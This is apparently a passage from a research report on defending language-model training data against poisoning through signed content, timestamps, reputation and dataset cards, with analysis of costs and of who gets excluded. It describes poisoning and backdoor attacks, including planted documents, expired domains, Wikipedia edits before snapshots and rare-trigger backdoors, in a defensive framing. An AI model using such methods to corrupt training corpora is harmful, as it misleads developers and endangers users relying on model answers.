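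Many other pages in the same Chinese network had no effect because they loaded their articles with scripts, so Common Crawl saved only empty pages. The press releases were ordinary web pages, so the crawler could read them.

In the cost formula, p is now the price of a placement. Publishers could include a signed statement that somebody had paid for the article, which developers could use to exclude it. A publisher that hides from its readers that an article was paid for would probably leave the statement out.

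### What timestamps add

All of these attacks rely on extra documents being easy to produce. Wang and Feizi suggest measuring an attack by time rather than by number of documents, since an attacker can post a thousand pages in an hour but can't go back and post them earlier. They define an attack's earliness as how long before the end of data collection it started, and its duration as the time between its first and last poisoned documents.

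Their defence trains a separate model on each month of data and lets the latest models vote. Suppose 24 monthly models are choosing a category for a news headline, and an attack started in the last eight months, so only the eight newest models can have trained on poisoned data. Of the 16 older models, 13 vote for "politics" and 3 for "travel". Even if all eight newer models vote for "travel", "politics" wins by 13 to 11, however many headlines the attacker planted.

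Wang and Feizi tested this on the HuffPost headlines. With 24 models, a sizeable share of the predictions were provably safe from attacks that had started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. But the task was only to sort headlines into 41 categories, and a model trained on the latest month got just 54 per cent right even without an attack. As with the voting defences for generated text, the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the pretrained model that all the classifiers shared.

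A developer could apply the idea more cheaply by waiting a year before training on new documents. This would give researchers time to expose a network like Pravda, just as a delay gives Wikipedia's editors time to repair vandalism. The model's knowledge would be less current, which matters more for some subjects than others. When Wang and Feizi trained a model on the last twelve months of headlines instead of only the latest month, its accuracy on world news fell from 59 to 26 per cent, but on travel it rose from 52 to 62 per cent. Advice on burns changes slowly, so a year's delay would do little harm there.

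The defence works only if attackers cannot backdate documents. A trusted timestamp proves that a document existed on the stated date, but not that anyone had published it. An attacker could sign and timestamp 250 false articles today, keep them private for two years, and then release them with genuine old dates. Nobody else could have examined them during those two years.

The date when an independent crawler first saw a page is better evidence for this purpose than a publisher's timestamp. Common Crawl's archives already show these dates. Publishers' timestamps are still useful for showing that an old document found late, such as an article from a newly opened archive, is as old as it looks. Neither kind of date stops someone who is willing to publish openly and wait, as Jia Tan did for more than two years.

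### Which scheme helps against which attack

Signatures stop an attack outright only if the attacker must change something another party has already signed. For poisoners who create new documents, signing mostly raises their costs or the risk that somebody will trace the poison later. The table covers the case where developers check publishers' signatures before cleaning the text, and a signed dataset records the source of every document.

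| Attack | Publishers' signatures | Signed datasets and pipelines | Reputation | Dataset cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying an expired domain | Stops it, if the developer knows the old owner's key | Stops changes made after the dataset's release | Does nothing | Aids tracing |
| Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot | Does nothing | Aids tracing | Does nothing | Aids tracing |
| Replacing files in a released dataset | Does nothing | Stops it | Does nothing | Does nothing, unless the card lists hashes |
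| Breaking into the system that builds a dataset | Does nothing | Raises the cost | Does nothing | Aids tracing |
| Opening new websites or accounts | Raises the cost, if identities are scarce | Aids tracing | Raises the cost, though fake stars are cheap | Does nothing |
| Commenting on other people's websites | Does nothing | Aids tracing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Stealing a publisher's key | Aids tracing | Aids tracing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
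| Paying a real publisher | Aids tracing | Aids tracing | Raises the cost | Does nothing |
| Recruiting volunteers with their own websites | Aids tracing | Aids tracing | Raises the cost | Does nothing |
| Planting pages for live search to find | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing, unless the search engine uses it | Does nothing |

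## What a corpus of signed documents would leave out

Publishers' signatures protect a training corpus only if the developer treats unsigned text differently, and the simplest way is to exclude it. At present this would leave almost nothing to train on. DCLM-Pool, a public collection of Common Crawl text, contains 240 trillion tokens, all from before 2023, according to Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. C2PA had no method for signing ordinary web pages until years later.

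A corpus of signed documents would leave out less as publishers signed new pages and went back over old ones, though it would still lack any text that nobody went back to sign. C2PA lets a later signer add a credential to a document with gaps in its history, and anyone who trusts that signer can then accept the document. A clinic could sign all its old articles in an afternoon, and a library could sign its scans of eighteenth-century books.

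### Text without a willing signer

A corpus of signed documents would leave out abandoned websites, because nobody is left to sign their pages. The number of such sites is hard to estimate, but about 12 per cent of the images in Conceptual Captions had gone offline within five years of its release. Other pages stay online for years after their owners lose interest, and those owners won't install signing software either.

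Personal websites are a larger group. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) searched Common Crawl releases from 2020 to 2023 for English-language sites with a page about their creator. It found 10.3 million and classified 2.6 million, about a quarter, as the work of individuals. A blogging service could sign its users' posts automatically, but someone who built a site by hand in 2009 would have to learn about the rule and care enough to sign their pages.

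A forum's operator could sign whole threads, but most of the people who wrote them won't return to sign their own posts. For example, *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed text that includes public chat logs from as early as 2004 about Ubuntu, a free operating system.

Some signed text would also be left out, because its signature was broken or removed before the text reached the corpus. There seems to be no good figure for how often this happens to text, but 62 per cent of the surviving images in the Conceptual Captions dataset no longer matched their original hashes. Social media platforms often strip embedded records from uploaded files. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the privacy research group World Privacy Forum, describes a large content delivery network (a company that stores and serves files for other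 websites) that discards a file's existing credentials unless the customer turns on a setting to keep them.

A developer could avoid nearly all these losses by accepting an archive's signature in place of the publisher's. Common Crawl could sign everything in its archive, including pages from abandoned sites. But it would also sign the poisoned pages, so requiring a signature would no longer keep out anything its crawler had saved.

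### Writers who cannot safely be identified

Other people could easily sign their work but have good reasons not to. Suppose the nurse writes an anonymous post about dangerous treatments at the clinic. A signature traceable to the nurse could get them fired, and in some countries a similar post about the government could lead to prison.

*C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a 2026 report by the human rights group WITNESS, examines this danger through seven fictional scenarios. WITNESS (2026) says about thirty experts reviewed the report. The group supports provenance records in principle but wants safeguards in place before the records become widespread.

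Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of the scenarios. In one, a documentary filmmaker records a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation. Her editing software adds her account details to every file it exports. She has never opened the advanced settings panel where she could have turned this off, so her name goes out with the clip.

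Leaving out the name may not keep the signer anonymous. In another scenario, an organisation that documents war crimes removes its identity from footage shot in a conflict zone. The footage still carries the signature of its editing tool, which the organisation has also used for work published under its own name. Few other people in the region use that tool, so a hostile government can work out who made the footage. The same could happen with text. If only forty people in a small country use a particular blogging plug-in, its signature on an anonymous essay narrows the suspects to forty.

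Signing can also leave a trace. When software requests a timestamp from an outside server, that server may record the writer's device and location, and the time of the request.

C2PA responds that credentials are optional and that creators can remove sensitive details. WITNESS (2022) welcomed both anonymous signing and redaction in the first version of the standard. In its guidance, C2PA also tells software makers to let creators choose whether to include their identity and location, and to ask for consent before collecting this data.

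The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA can't make companies follow this guidance. Redaction also has limits, since the file usually still shows what kind of information was removed. According to C2PA's own assessment of possible harms, redacted information may remain accessible in some cases, and governments could use certificates to suppress speech or persecute journalists.

Redaction also leaves the signer's certificate in place. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, explains that an issuer can always recognise a certificate it has issued, and compares four ways to protect the signer:

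| Method | Can readers link two documents by the same signer? | Can the issuer recognise the signer? | Does the current standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate the signer makes | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for every document | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signatures | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof that a valid signature exists | No | No | Partly |

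Google uses the second method for photographs from the Pixel 10. The third would let a journalist prove that they work for a particular news agency without revealing who they are. The fourth would let them sign in the normal way and then replace the identifying details with a proof. Paquin has built prototypes of both, but existing validators can't read the results.

These methods make it harder to limit poisoning. A developer who accepts at most ten documents per signer has to know which documents share a signer, and three of the four methods hide this. The issuer could enforce the limit instead, for example by giving each person ten single-use certificates a year. The developer would not learn who had signed, but the issuer would, and a court or government could demand its records. Certificates that people make for themselves don't need an issuer, but a poisoner can make a million of them.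 Without some other way to limit how often each person signs, developers are therefore most exposed to poisoning under the methods that best protect whistleblowers.

### Would signing still be optional?

Signing would remain a real choice for individual writers. Those who refused could still publish and be read, and would lose only a place in the training corpus. Lucy and colleagues point out that some creators would rather not have their work in training data at all.

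People who risk punishment for what they write would have less choice about staying out of a signed corpus, and they often write about whoever might punish them. If they stay out while a state broadcaster buys certificates and signs everything, a model will learn from far more documents that give the government's version of events than the critics' version. A signed-only rule could therefore bias a model towards official accounts in repressive countries even if nobody tried to poison it.

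Signing could also become less of a choice over time. In 2022, WITNESS asked what would happen to people without manifests if manifests became a required source of trust. World Privacy Forum finds that a missing credential can already count against a file. The filmmaker in the 2026 scenario uses credential software only because her distributors require it. Publishers who want to influence chatbots might require it of their writers. A government could go further and make journalists register their identity before their work could carry a verified credential. Techdirt quotes WITNESS's warning that this would need no change to the C2PA standard.

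One partial solution is for a publisher to sign on the author's behalf. A newspaper could sign an anonymous column with its own key, and readers would learn only which newspaper published it. This works for authors who can find a publisher willing to protect them. A nurse's anonymous post on a free blogging service would carry only the service's signature. That would protect the nurse, but a developer would learn almost nothing from the signature, because people trying to poison training data can use the same service.

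### Whose writing filters already remove

Developers already discard most of the web, and studies of their filters show how a rule that looks neutral can favour some writers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3. The filter scores a page by whether it looks more like books, Wikipedia and pages shared on Reddit than like random web text. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers.

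Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With other factors held constant, each of these differences went with a rise of roughly 1 percentage point in a school's average score:

- an urban share of the population 14 points higher
- a share of adults with degrees 17 points higher
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students

These effects are small, and together the factors in the analysis explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. But the effects add up when one school has all the advantages and another has none. Gururangan and colleagues also found no significant difference between the filter's scores for articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets.

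A signature rule would ignore style, unlike the quality filter, which scored opinion pieces about 5 points lower if they used words like "I" and "you". It would instead favor publishers whose software supports signing. All the newspapers in the study used the same website template, so if the template's supplier switched on signing, poor rural schools and rich urban ones would qualify at the same time. If the supplier did nothing or charged a fee, many or all of them could be excluded together. A few software companies could therefore have more influence than the writers over who gets into a corpus.

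Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters and found that organisations' pages fared worse than individuals' pages. They had expected the opposite, since organisations can afford editors. One set of rules, from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, often because they were lists of products. A rule that kept only signed pages would probably reverse this result, because a company is more likely than a hobbyist to have someone to manage certificates.

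They also found that a program for recognising English was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages linked to East Asia as pages linked to Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed another check for English. Such programs sometimes misclassified the names of people, places and products as another language, and they penalised pages that used two languages. Signing wouldn't cause these errors, but a developer who checked signatures and then ran the usual filters would exclude people who hadn't signed as well as people whose pages the filters wrongly removed.

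#### Languages with little text to spare

The same rate of signing would hurt some languages much more than others. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) presents a Hindi corpus of about 90 billion tokens, built partly because web crawls often cover less-resourced languages thinly. If 1 per cent of it were signed, 0.9 billion tokens would remain. In a sample of DCLM-Pool, an English filter kept 28.2 per cent of the text, so 1 per cent of the English in the full pool would be about

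0.01 × 0.282 × 240 trillion ≈ 677 billion tokens

This is roughly 750 times as much. The comparison overstates the relative amount of English, because only the Hindi corpus has been filtered for quality. Still, a developer could train a modest model on 677 billion tokens, while 0.9 billion is very little.

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) reports that many languages don't have even enough good text to train a quality filter, and that a filter trained on many languages together often did better than one trained on a single language. Developers can therefore use data from languages with more text to build filters for languages with less, but each document would still need its own signature.

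### What restricted corpora cost in performance

There is probably too little signed text to train a useful model on it alone. The closest evidence comes from experiments that restricted training data for legal or ethical reasons.

Kandpal and colleagues wanted to know whether training only on openly licensed and out-of-copyright text could produce a good model. They collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including patents dating back to 1782, British parliamentary debates, scientific papers, computer code and transcripts of more than a million videos. To find openly licensed web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand.

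Kandpal and colleagues first trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on their data beat those trained on three other openly licensed collections in every test, but a model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus chosen without regard to licences, did better on most tests. Their model did best on exam-style questions about science and other academic subjects, and clearly worse on everyday common sense, such as choosing a sensible ending to a description of someone doing a chore. They suggest that their data lacked relevant text, and point to research linking one of the common-sense tests to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports.

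They then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat comparable models trained on unlicensed text on more than half of the benchmarks and was particularly good at programming. For the second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, they ran short of new material and used some sources as many as 16 times. It was still competitive with Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both on most tests. That comparison mainly shows how much extra training helps, but a developer with a small corpus can train only so long before having to reuse data.

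#### Leaving out websites that block AI crawlers

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested a milder restriction. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which eliminated 8 per cent of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the full corpus and one on the reduced corpus, each on 100 billion tokens.

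Models trained on the full corpus and on the reduced one did about equally well on ten tests of general knowledge, averaging 42.5 and 42.8 per cent. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well cut another 4 per cent of the tokens and left the average at 42.6. The models trained on less data were worse at some other tasks, such as using facts from tables and lists and rejecting false claims written to mislead them.

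Medicine was the main exception among the subjects tested. The team continued training a model that had already learned from 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, both with and without medical pages from sites that blocked crawlers. Adding those pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent, and on a set covering public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. In a much shorter training run, the biomedical research score did not improve. The effect is small, but it suggests that good medical text is harder to replace than news.

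News was easy to replace partly because copies of it remained. Documents that shared a long passage with the *New York Times* made up 0.354 per cent of the full corpus and still made up 0.267 per cent after the newspaper's own site was removed, often because other sites had republished its articles.

#### Why a signed corpus would differ

In their experiments, Fan and colleagues removed mainly large publishers, and they think the small ones they kept made up for much of the loss. A signed-only rule would probably do the reverse, at least at first, keeping large publishers that can afford to sign and removing the small sites and unauthorised copies that had filled the gap. It would also remove far more than 8 per cent.

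The Common Pile's selection rule is closer in strictness to a signing requirement, but it accepted any document with a suitable licence or an expired copyright, so it has plenty of old books, court records and forum posts. A signed corpus would have far fewer of these unless archives signed them. It would probably also be short of blogs and hobby sites, as the Common Pile is, so Comma's weakness in everyday common sense may be the best available hint of how a model trained on signed documents would perform.

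Publishers who can sign may also refuse to let developers use their work. News, science and health sites were prominent among those blocking crawlers, and many of them are the kind of publisher most likely to adopt credentials. They could include the refusal in the credential, with a "do not train" tag. As a result, only a small part of the signed text might be available for training.

#### Does more text always help?

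Mohri and colleagues offer evidence against strict selection of any kind. They applied five common filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, then trained models of different sizes on the filtered and unfiltered text. The strictest filter left 2.1 per cent of the text. The smallest models did better with filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered sample after enough passes through it. The larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

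This may not affect developers for some time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of DCLM-Pool might become better than training on a filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each token, one pass through the pool with a trillion-parameter model would take

6 × 10¹² × 2.4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations

The threshold is about 700 times higher. With less computation than that, a smaller and better corpus can produce a better model. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that, for German, several passes through a small, carefully filtered set worked better than a single pass through a larger, less filtered one. But those filters selected for coherent, factual and clearly explained text, and there is no reason to expect the same benefit from selecting text because its publisher had a signing plug-in.

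A model that tolerates junk text can still be vulnerable to poisoning. Random words did little harm to the larger models, but Souly and colleagues were able to plant a backdoor by putting random tokens after a trigger phrase. Mohri and colleagues accept that false text written to look like good text could do damage. They didn't find large amounts of it in Common Crawl, but a few hundred planted documents would be easy to miss.

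### Giving unsigned text less weight

A developer can use unsigned documents less often instead of excluding them. Corpus builders already do this with whole sources. Kandpal and colleagues trained a test model on each of their larger sources, then used the better sources more often, repeating some up to six times during training on a trillion tokens. They expected repetitive, oddly worded text such as patents to need less weight than its volume would give it.

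Suppose a developer includes each unsigned document with probability w. If a backdoor needs N poisoned documents, the attacker now has to get about

N / w

of them into the pool. With w = 0.2, a backdoor that took 250 documents would take 1,250. This helps a little, but the extra thousand articles cost only a few dollars to write, while the developer gives up 80 per cent of all honest unsigned text.

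Repeating signed documents more often, a gentler measure than training only on them, probably wouldn't prevent backdoors. A backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data, so extra copies of good text don't weaken it. Repetition could even help an attacker who got poisoned documents signed. If the developer used each signed document six times, 42 poisoned ones would produce 252 exposures, although repeated copies may teach a model less than new documents do.

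The order of training might matter more. Kandpal and colleagues used only selected high-quality sources in the final stage of training Comma. In the same way, a developer could use unsigned text only in the early stages and finish with signed text, in the hope that later training would weaken anything planted earlier. In the tests of clean training, this worked for only some planted behaviour, so it would be a useful precaution at best.

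A developer could also use signed articles to train a classifier that selects similar unsigned text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that small high-quality collections are generally more useful for training a filter than for training the model itself, because they lack variety. The classifier would let in unsigned writers who sound like the signed ones and keep out many who don't, which is how the GPT-3 filter came to rate text from wealthy school districts more highly. A poisoner could get past the developer's classifier by having a chatbot imitate the signed articles.

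### Telling the model where text came from

A developer can also keep every document and put a label in front of it, such as its web address or the word "signed". The model then learns what kind of text tends to follow each label.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues tried this with web addresses in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They left the addresses out in the last part of training so that the model would also work without them. The finished model matched an ordinarily trained one while using less text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained a model to memorise useful facts from artificial data that also contained junk. The junk greatly reduced how much the model could store, as Mohri and colleagues also note. When a domain name marked the useful text, the model stored more of it, although the training data did not label any domain as reliable.

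A small calculation shows how labels could help against ordinary falsehoods. Suppose a tenth of the text about burns is signed. Signed articles recommend 20 minutes of cooling 99 per cent of the time, and unsigned ones 80 per cent of the time. A model that reproduced these proportions without labels would recommend 20 minutes with probability

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.819

If the developer put the "signed" label in front of every question, the figure could rise to 0.99. The model would still have learned vocabulary, grammar and much else from the unsigned articles.

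Backdoors are a harder problem, because this calculation depends on signed and unsigned sources discussing the same subject. A poisoner picks a trigger that appears almost nowhere else, so no signed document shows the model how to respond to it properly. The model might associate the planted behaviour only with unsigned text, or it might produce that behaviour whenever the trigger appears. The experiments with labels measured how efficiently models learned and did not include an attacker, so they don't show which would happen. Leaving out the labels at the end of training could also weaken any separation the model had learned between signed and unsigned text.

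Labels would at least make it easier to investigate a bad answer. Fan and colleagues mention source-aware training, which links each document with information about its source so that a model can cite where its answers come from. If the model gave dangerous advice about burns, the citation could point the developer towards the documents responsible.

A label is only as reliable as the signature or web address behind it, so an attacker could still get a trusted label by posting comments, stealing a key or buying an expired domain.

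## What signing costs and whether it favours large firms

Cryptography accounts for very little of the cost of signing. A computer can sign an article in well under a millisecond, and at least one issuer now provides certificates for free. Publishers pay mainly for staff time, software changes and the work of getting onto a trust list. A large organisation can spread those costs over far more articles than a small one, so critics suspect that a signing requirement would favour the biggest publishers and AI companies over smaller ones.

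### What a trusted certificate requires

For some years, a few hundred dollars could buy a certificate that C2PA's own checking site would accept. *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports that the security researcher Neal Krawetz put the price at $289. C2PA was then using an interim list of accepted signers, which it froze on 1 January 2026 in favour of its official trust list.

To get a certificate from an issuer on the official list, a company now has to go through several steps, which C2PA's *FAQs* and SSL.com's guide *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* describe:

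1. The company signs a legal agreement with C2PA.
2. It shows that its signing product follows the standard, and explains in writing how the product stores keys and prevents misuse.
3. C2PA approves the product and adds it to a public list.
4. An issuer on the trust list checks the company's business registration and the product, then issues the certificate.

C2PA charges no licence fee and doesn't require applicants to become members. Certificate issuers set their own prices. The programme has two levels of assurance, and the higher one requires stricter controls, such as keeping keys in secure hardware.

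The checks were fairly light when the programme began. Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) summarises a talk by Scott Perry, who helped design the programme. Perry explained that applicants would at first vouch for their own products, because C2PA could not yet hold them to the standard. C2PA planned to add independent assessment and set fees later. Golaszewski and colleagues criticised this reliance on companies' own reports. Independent assessment would answer their criticism but make approval harder for small developers to afford.

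SSL.com, an issuer on the list, began offering free certificates in mid-2026. Its product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, offers one certificate for a year and 2,500 trusted timestamps, although other SSL.com pages list 10,000 timestamps. Grove, SSL.com's chief executive, says in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that the offer is meant to avoid "a standard that only enterprises can fully participate in". The company also sells a premium service, so Grove has a commercial interest in wider signing.

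The offer helps companies that make signing products more than it helps the clinic. Applicants must already have C2PA's approval, and each product needs its own certificate. If 10,000 small websites used one free plug-in and each published an article a week, the plug-in would need 520,000 timestamps a year. The free allowance of 2,500 would cover less than 0.5 per cent of them. A hobbyist who wrote their own publishing software would probably fail the business registration check, even though the certificate is free.

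### A blog, a newspaper and an AI developer

The cheapest option for a one-person site is a blogging service or plug-in that signs automatically. The owner might spend an hour on it and never have to handle a signing key. But the signature identifies only the service or plug-in, and adding the owner's verified name requires a separate identity certificate. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, says one costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. IPTC's *Start signing your news content using C2PA in 5 steps* (2025) recommended one that cost about €200 to €300.

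Identity checks can also take longer than a small business expects. A software developer who writes the blog amplitudes spent two months sending an issuer bank statements, utility bills and company documents for a code-signing certificate. The developer gave up when the issuer told them to hire a notary because the company was less than three years old. This is one person's experience with a different type of certificate, but publishers' identity certificates involve similar checks.

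A site owner can avoid all this by making their own certificate for free, but only developers who had added it to their list of trusted certificates would accept it.

A newspaper can put its own tools through C2PA's programme or buy an approved product. IPTC says that either way, most of the money goes on fitting signing into the newsroom's existing work. Staff have to keep the content management system and delivery network from stripping the credentials, and sign every resized version of each image. In March 2025, Tami Hoffman of the British news producer ITN said that the upfront resources needed were "holding a lot of newsrooms back", according to Pennington (2025). The BBC, which helped to found C2PA, was still running trials at the time. DigiCert (2026) warns that free signing software doesn't provide everything needed to run a signing service that others will keep trusting. DigiCert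 sells such services, but IPTC's account of the costs supports the warning.

Suppose the work takes two engineers three months, and each costs the newspaper $150,000 a year:

2 × 0.25 × $150,000 = $75,000

A $300 identity certificate adds less than half of one per cent to the first-year cost. Key storage can cost a few dollars a month if a cloud provider keeps the key in shared secure hardware, or roughly $1,000 a month for a dedicated device. A site with HuffPost's output of about 2,700 articles a month would pay around $2.30 per article in the first year. A local weekly that publishes 1,000 articles a year would pay about $75 per article if it needed the same work. In practice, it would buy a simpler product or wait for its software supplier to add signing.

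An AI developer doesn't need a certificate to check other people's signatures. To sign its own datasets, it can use Sigstore, which is free and has no approval process for products. The table gives rough costs for all four approaches.

| Approach | One-person site | Newspaper | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers' signatures | Almost nothing through a signing host, or a few hundred dollars a year with a verified name | Tens of thousands of dollars to set up, mostly for staff | Little computing, but a lot of work deciding whom to trust |
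| Signed datasets and pipelines | Nothing | Nothing | Free signatures, plus engineers' time to record each step |
| Reputation | Years of earning links | Little, for an established title | Almost nothing |
| Dataset cards | Nothing | Nothing, unless it releases its archive as a dataset | A few days for a small dataset, and more for public filings that lawyers have to review |

Signed datasets and cards cost small publishers nothing because the developer or dataset maintainer does all the work. Reputation looks inexpensive in the table only because new sites, rather than the developer, spend years earning links.

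### Ten billion checks

Suppose a developer checks one signature on each of 10 billion documents, and a processor core can check 10,000 signatures a second. The job takes

10,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 278 core-hours

At 5 cents per core-hour, this costs about $14.

The assumed speed is realistic. Ed25519 is one of the signature methods that C2PA accepts, and its designers published a benchmark in 2011. Checking one signature took 273,364 processor cycles, so each core of their 2.4-gigahertz processor could manage

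2,400,000,000 / 273,364 ≈ 8,780 signatures a second

At that speed, the job would take 316 core-hours. Checking signatures in batches of 64 roughly doubled the speed, and processors have improved a good deal since.

A full check takes more work, because the certificates, the timestamp and the publisher's name all carry signatures of their own. Five signatures per document would bring the total to about 1,400 core-hours, or $70. The developer also has to hash the pages. If 10 billion pages average 100 kilobytes each, they total a petabyte, and a core that hashes a gigabyte a second would need another 278 hours. Storing the raw pages so that somebody can repeat the checks would cost more than the checks themselves, around $20,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices.

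Decisions that need a person cost even more. Vetting 500 medical publishers at half a day each would take 250 working days, roughly a year of one employee's time. Investigating broken signatures could take far longer. If ordinary processing broke the signatures on 0.1 per cent of 10 billion documents, the developer would have 10 million failures. Checking each for one minute would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 90 years of full-time work.

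No developer would do that, so developers' software would probably treat documents that fail verification as unsigned. This would hurt small publishers most, because they are the least likely to have someone who notices that a delivery network is damaging their credentials.

Computing is a large expense only for developers who want to prove what they trained on. Liu and Sharma's method lengthened training by up to 19 per cent in their largest test. At that rate, the proof would add as much as $1.9 million to the cost of a $10 million training run.

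### Large firms in C2PA

The argument that signing entrenches large firms starts with who writes the rules. In November 2026, C2PA's *Membership* page listed 11 steering members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. At least five train large language models, and only the BBC publishes news as part of its main business.

Seats on C2PA's steering committee are by invitation. In membership documents from 2025, the Joint Development Foundation, which provides C2PA's legal structure, set the annual fee at $27,000 for steering members and $5,000 for general members, who must also join the Linux Foundation. Contributors pay nothing, but they have no vote when a working group can't reach consensus. The steering committee approves the final version of every specification. When its members disagree, a decision needs the votes of three quarters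 of those who attend regularly. If all 11 attend regularly, a proposal needs nine votes, so any three members can block it.

The committee also governs the conformance programme. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* lists employees of Arm and Google among the three co-chairs of the task force that built the programme. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher assurance level. Approval has commercial value because C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) encourages purchasers to choose approved products.

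These facts show that large firms could shape the rules to suit themselves, but not that they have. Anyone may use the specification without paying for a licence. The general members include the Associated Press and WITNESS, a critic of the standard. Small companies such as Encypher and Trufo have won approval for their products, and so has IPTC, a non-profit that signs the pictures on its own website.

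Becoming an issuer is harder for a small organisation. Truepic's *The only way for scaled enterprises to get C2PA certificates* puts the cost of setting up a certificate authority at five to six figures. Truepic has a reason to emphasise the expense, because it wants customers to use its own authority instead. Still, Wondrasek could confirm only two approved issuers in early 2026, DigiCert and SSL.com.

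C2PA also can't control training data through its list, because it lets validators add other issuers. A developer can therefore accept a clinic as an issuer even if C2PA doesn't know the clinic exists.

### The news publishers' list

C2PA's list covers products, so a developer looking for reputable newspapers would more likely use IPTC's Verified News Publishers List. Software that follows the identity specification has to support this list. IPTC confirms that the organisations on it publish news, but does not judge whether the news is accurate.

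Established publishers joined the list first. IPTC names six public broadcasters (the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, WDR, Deutsche Welle, France Télévisions and RTÉ) and two news agencies (Agence France-Presse and NTB), and says more publishers are joining.

IPTC's rules help to explain this. IPTC (2024) said that applications were not fully open and that it would choose candidates partly by how easily it could confirm their identity, which may be easier for its own members. It also considered whether the list already served a publisher's market. Publishers don't have to be members to be listed, but a company that wants full voting rights pays €5,170 a year, according to IPTC's *Become a Member*. By July 2026, any news publisher could start an application with a short online form, but IPTC still had to approve it.

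The certificate policy that IPTC (2026) updated in November accepts certificates from five issuers, each of which must confirm that the publisher is a real organisation registered in a country the issuer supports. IPTC won't list a certificate that a software supplier shares among several customers, because that would make every one of those customers a verified news publisher. Small papers that rely on a supplier's certificate must therefore get their own. IPTC says its requirements may be restrictive while it controls the number of early participants, and it expects to change them.

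If AI developers used this list to choose training data today, they would get a lot of public broadcasting and very little local news. They would also get nothing from the clinic, which can't apply because it isn't a news publisher.

### Who already has the old web

The last step in the argument is that if everyone had to train on signed text from now on, AI companies that had already collected the unsigned web could keep using their copies, while newcomers could not build their own.

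Newcomers can also get much of the old web, since anyone can download Common Crawl's archives, which go back to 2008. Established companies have the advantage with pages that Common Crawl never saved or that websites now block. Fan and colleagues' experiments suggest that blocked pages add almost nothing to a model's general knowledge and a little to its knowledge of medicine.

Established companies also have models trained on the unsigned web, and can use them to write new training text, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. A company could sign this text with an accurate credential naming the model and the date, even though the knowledge in the text came from unsigned pages. A newcomer could do the same with an openly available model if the licence allowed it, but the text would probably be worse.

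Licensing deals already favour companies with money. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, and Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year. The companies didn't need content credentials for these deals, so signing is not the main cause of the advantage. Signing could increase the advantage if the publishers that sign first are the ones that already sell exclusive access.

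How much a signing rule favoured established companies would depend on how it treated old data. If the rule covered every document in a new training run, no company could train on its unsigned private archives. If it covered only documents collected after a certain date, established companies could keep using archives that nobody else could legally rebuild. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by exempting public archives such as Common Crawl's, but that would also allow training on the poisoned documents already in them.

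### What small publishers and developers could gain

Supporters of signing reply that small publishers are worse off without it. A large newspaper can afford lawyers to show that a developer used its articles. With a signature and an independent timestamp, the clinic could cheaply show that it had the burns article before any copy appeared elsewhere. If the developer had also signed the Merkle root of its corpus, it could prove to the clinic that the corpus contained the exact text. The clinic could also use its credential to refuse permission for AI training. IPTC reports that the European Commission is considering whether to accept this kind of signed refusal as one of several ways to opt out, with a decision due in late 2026.

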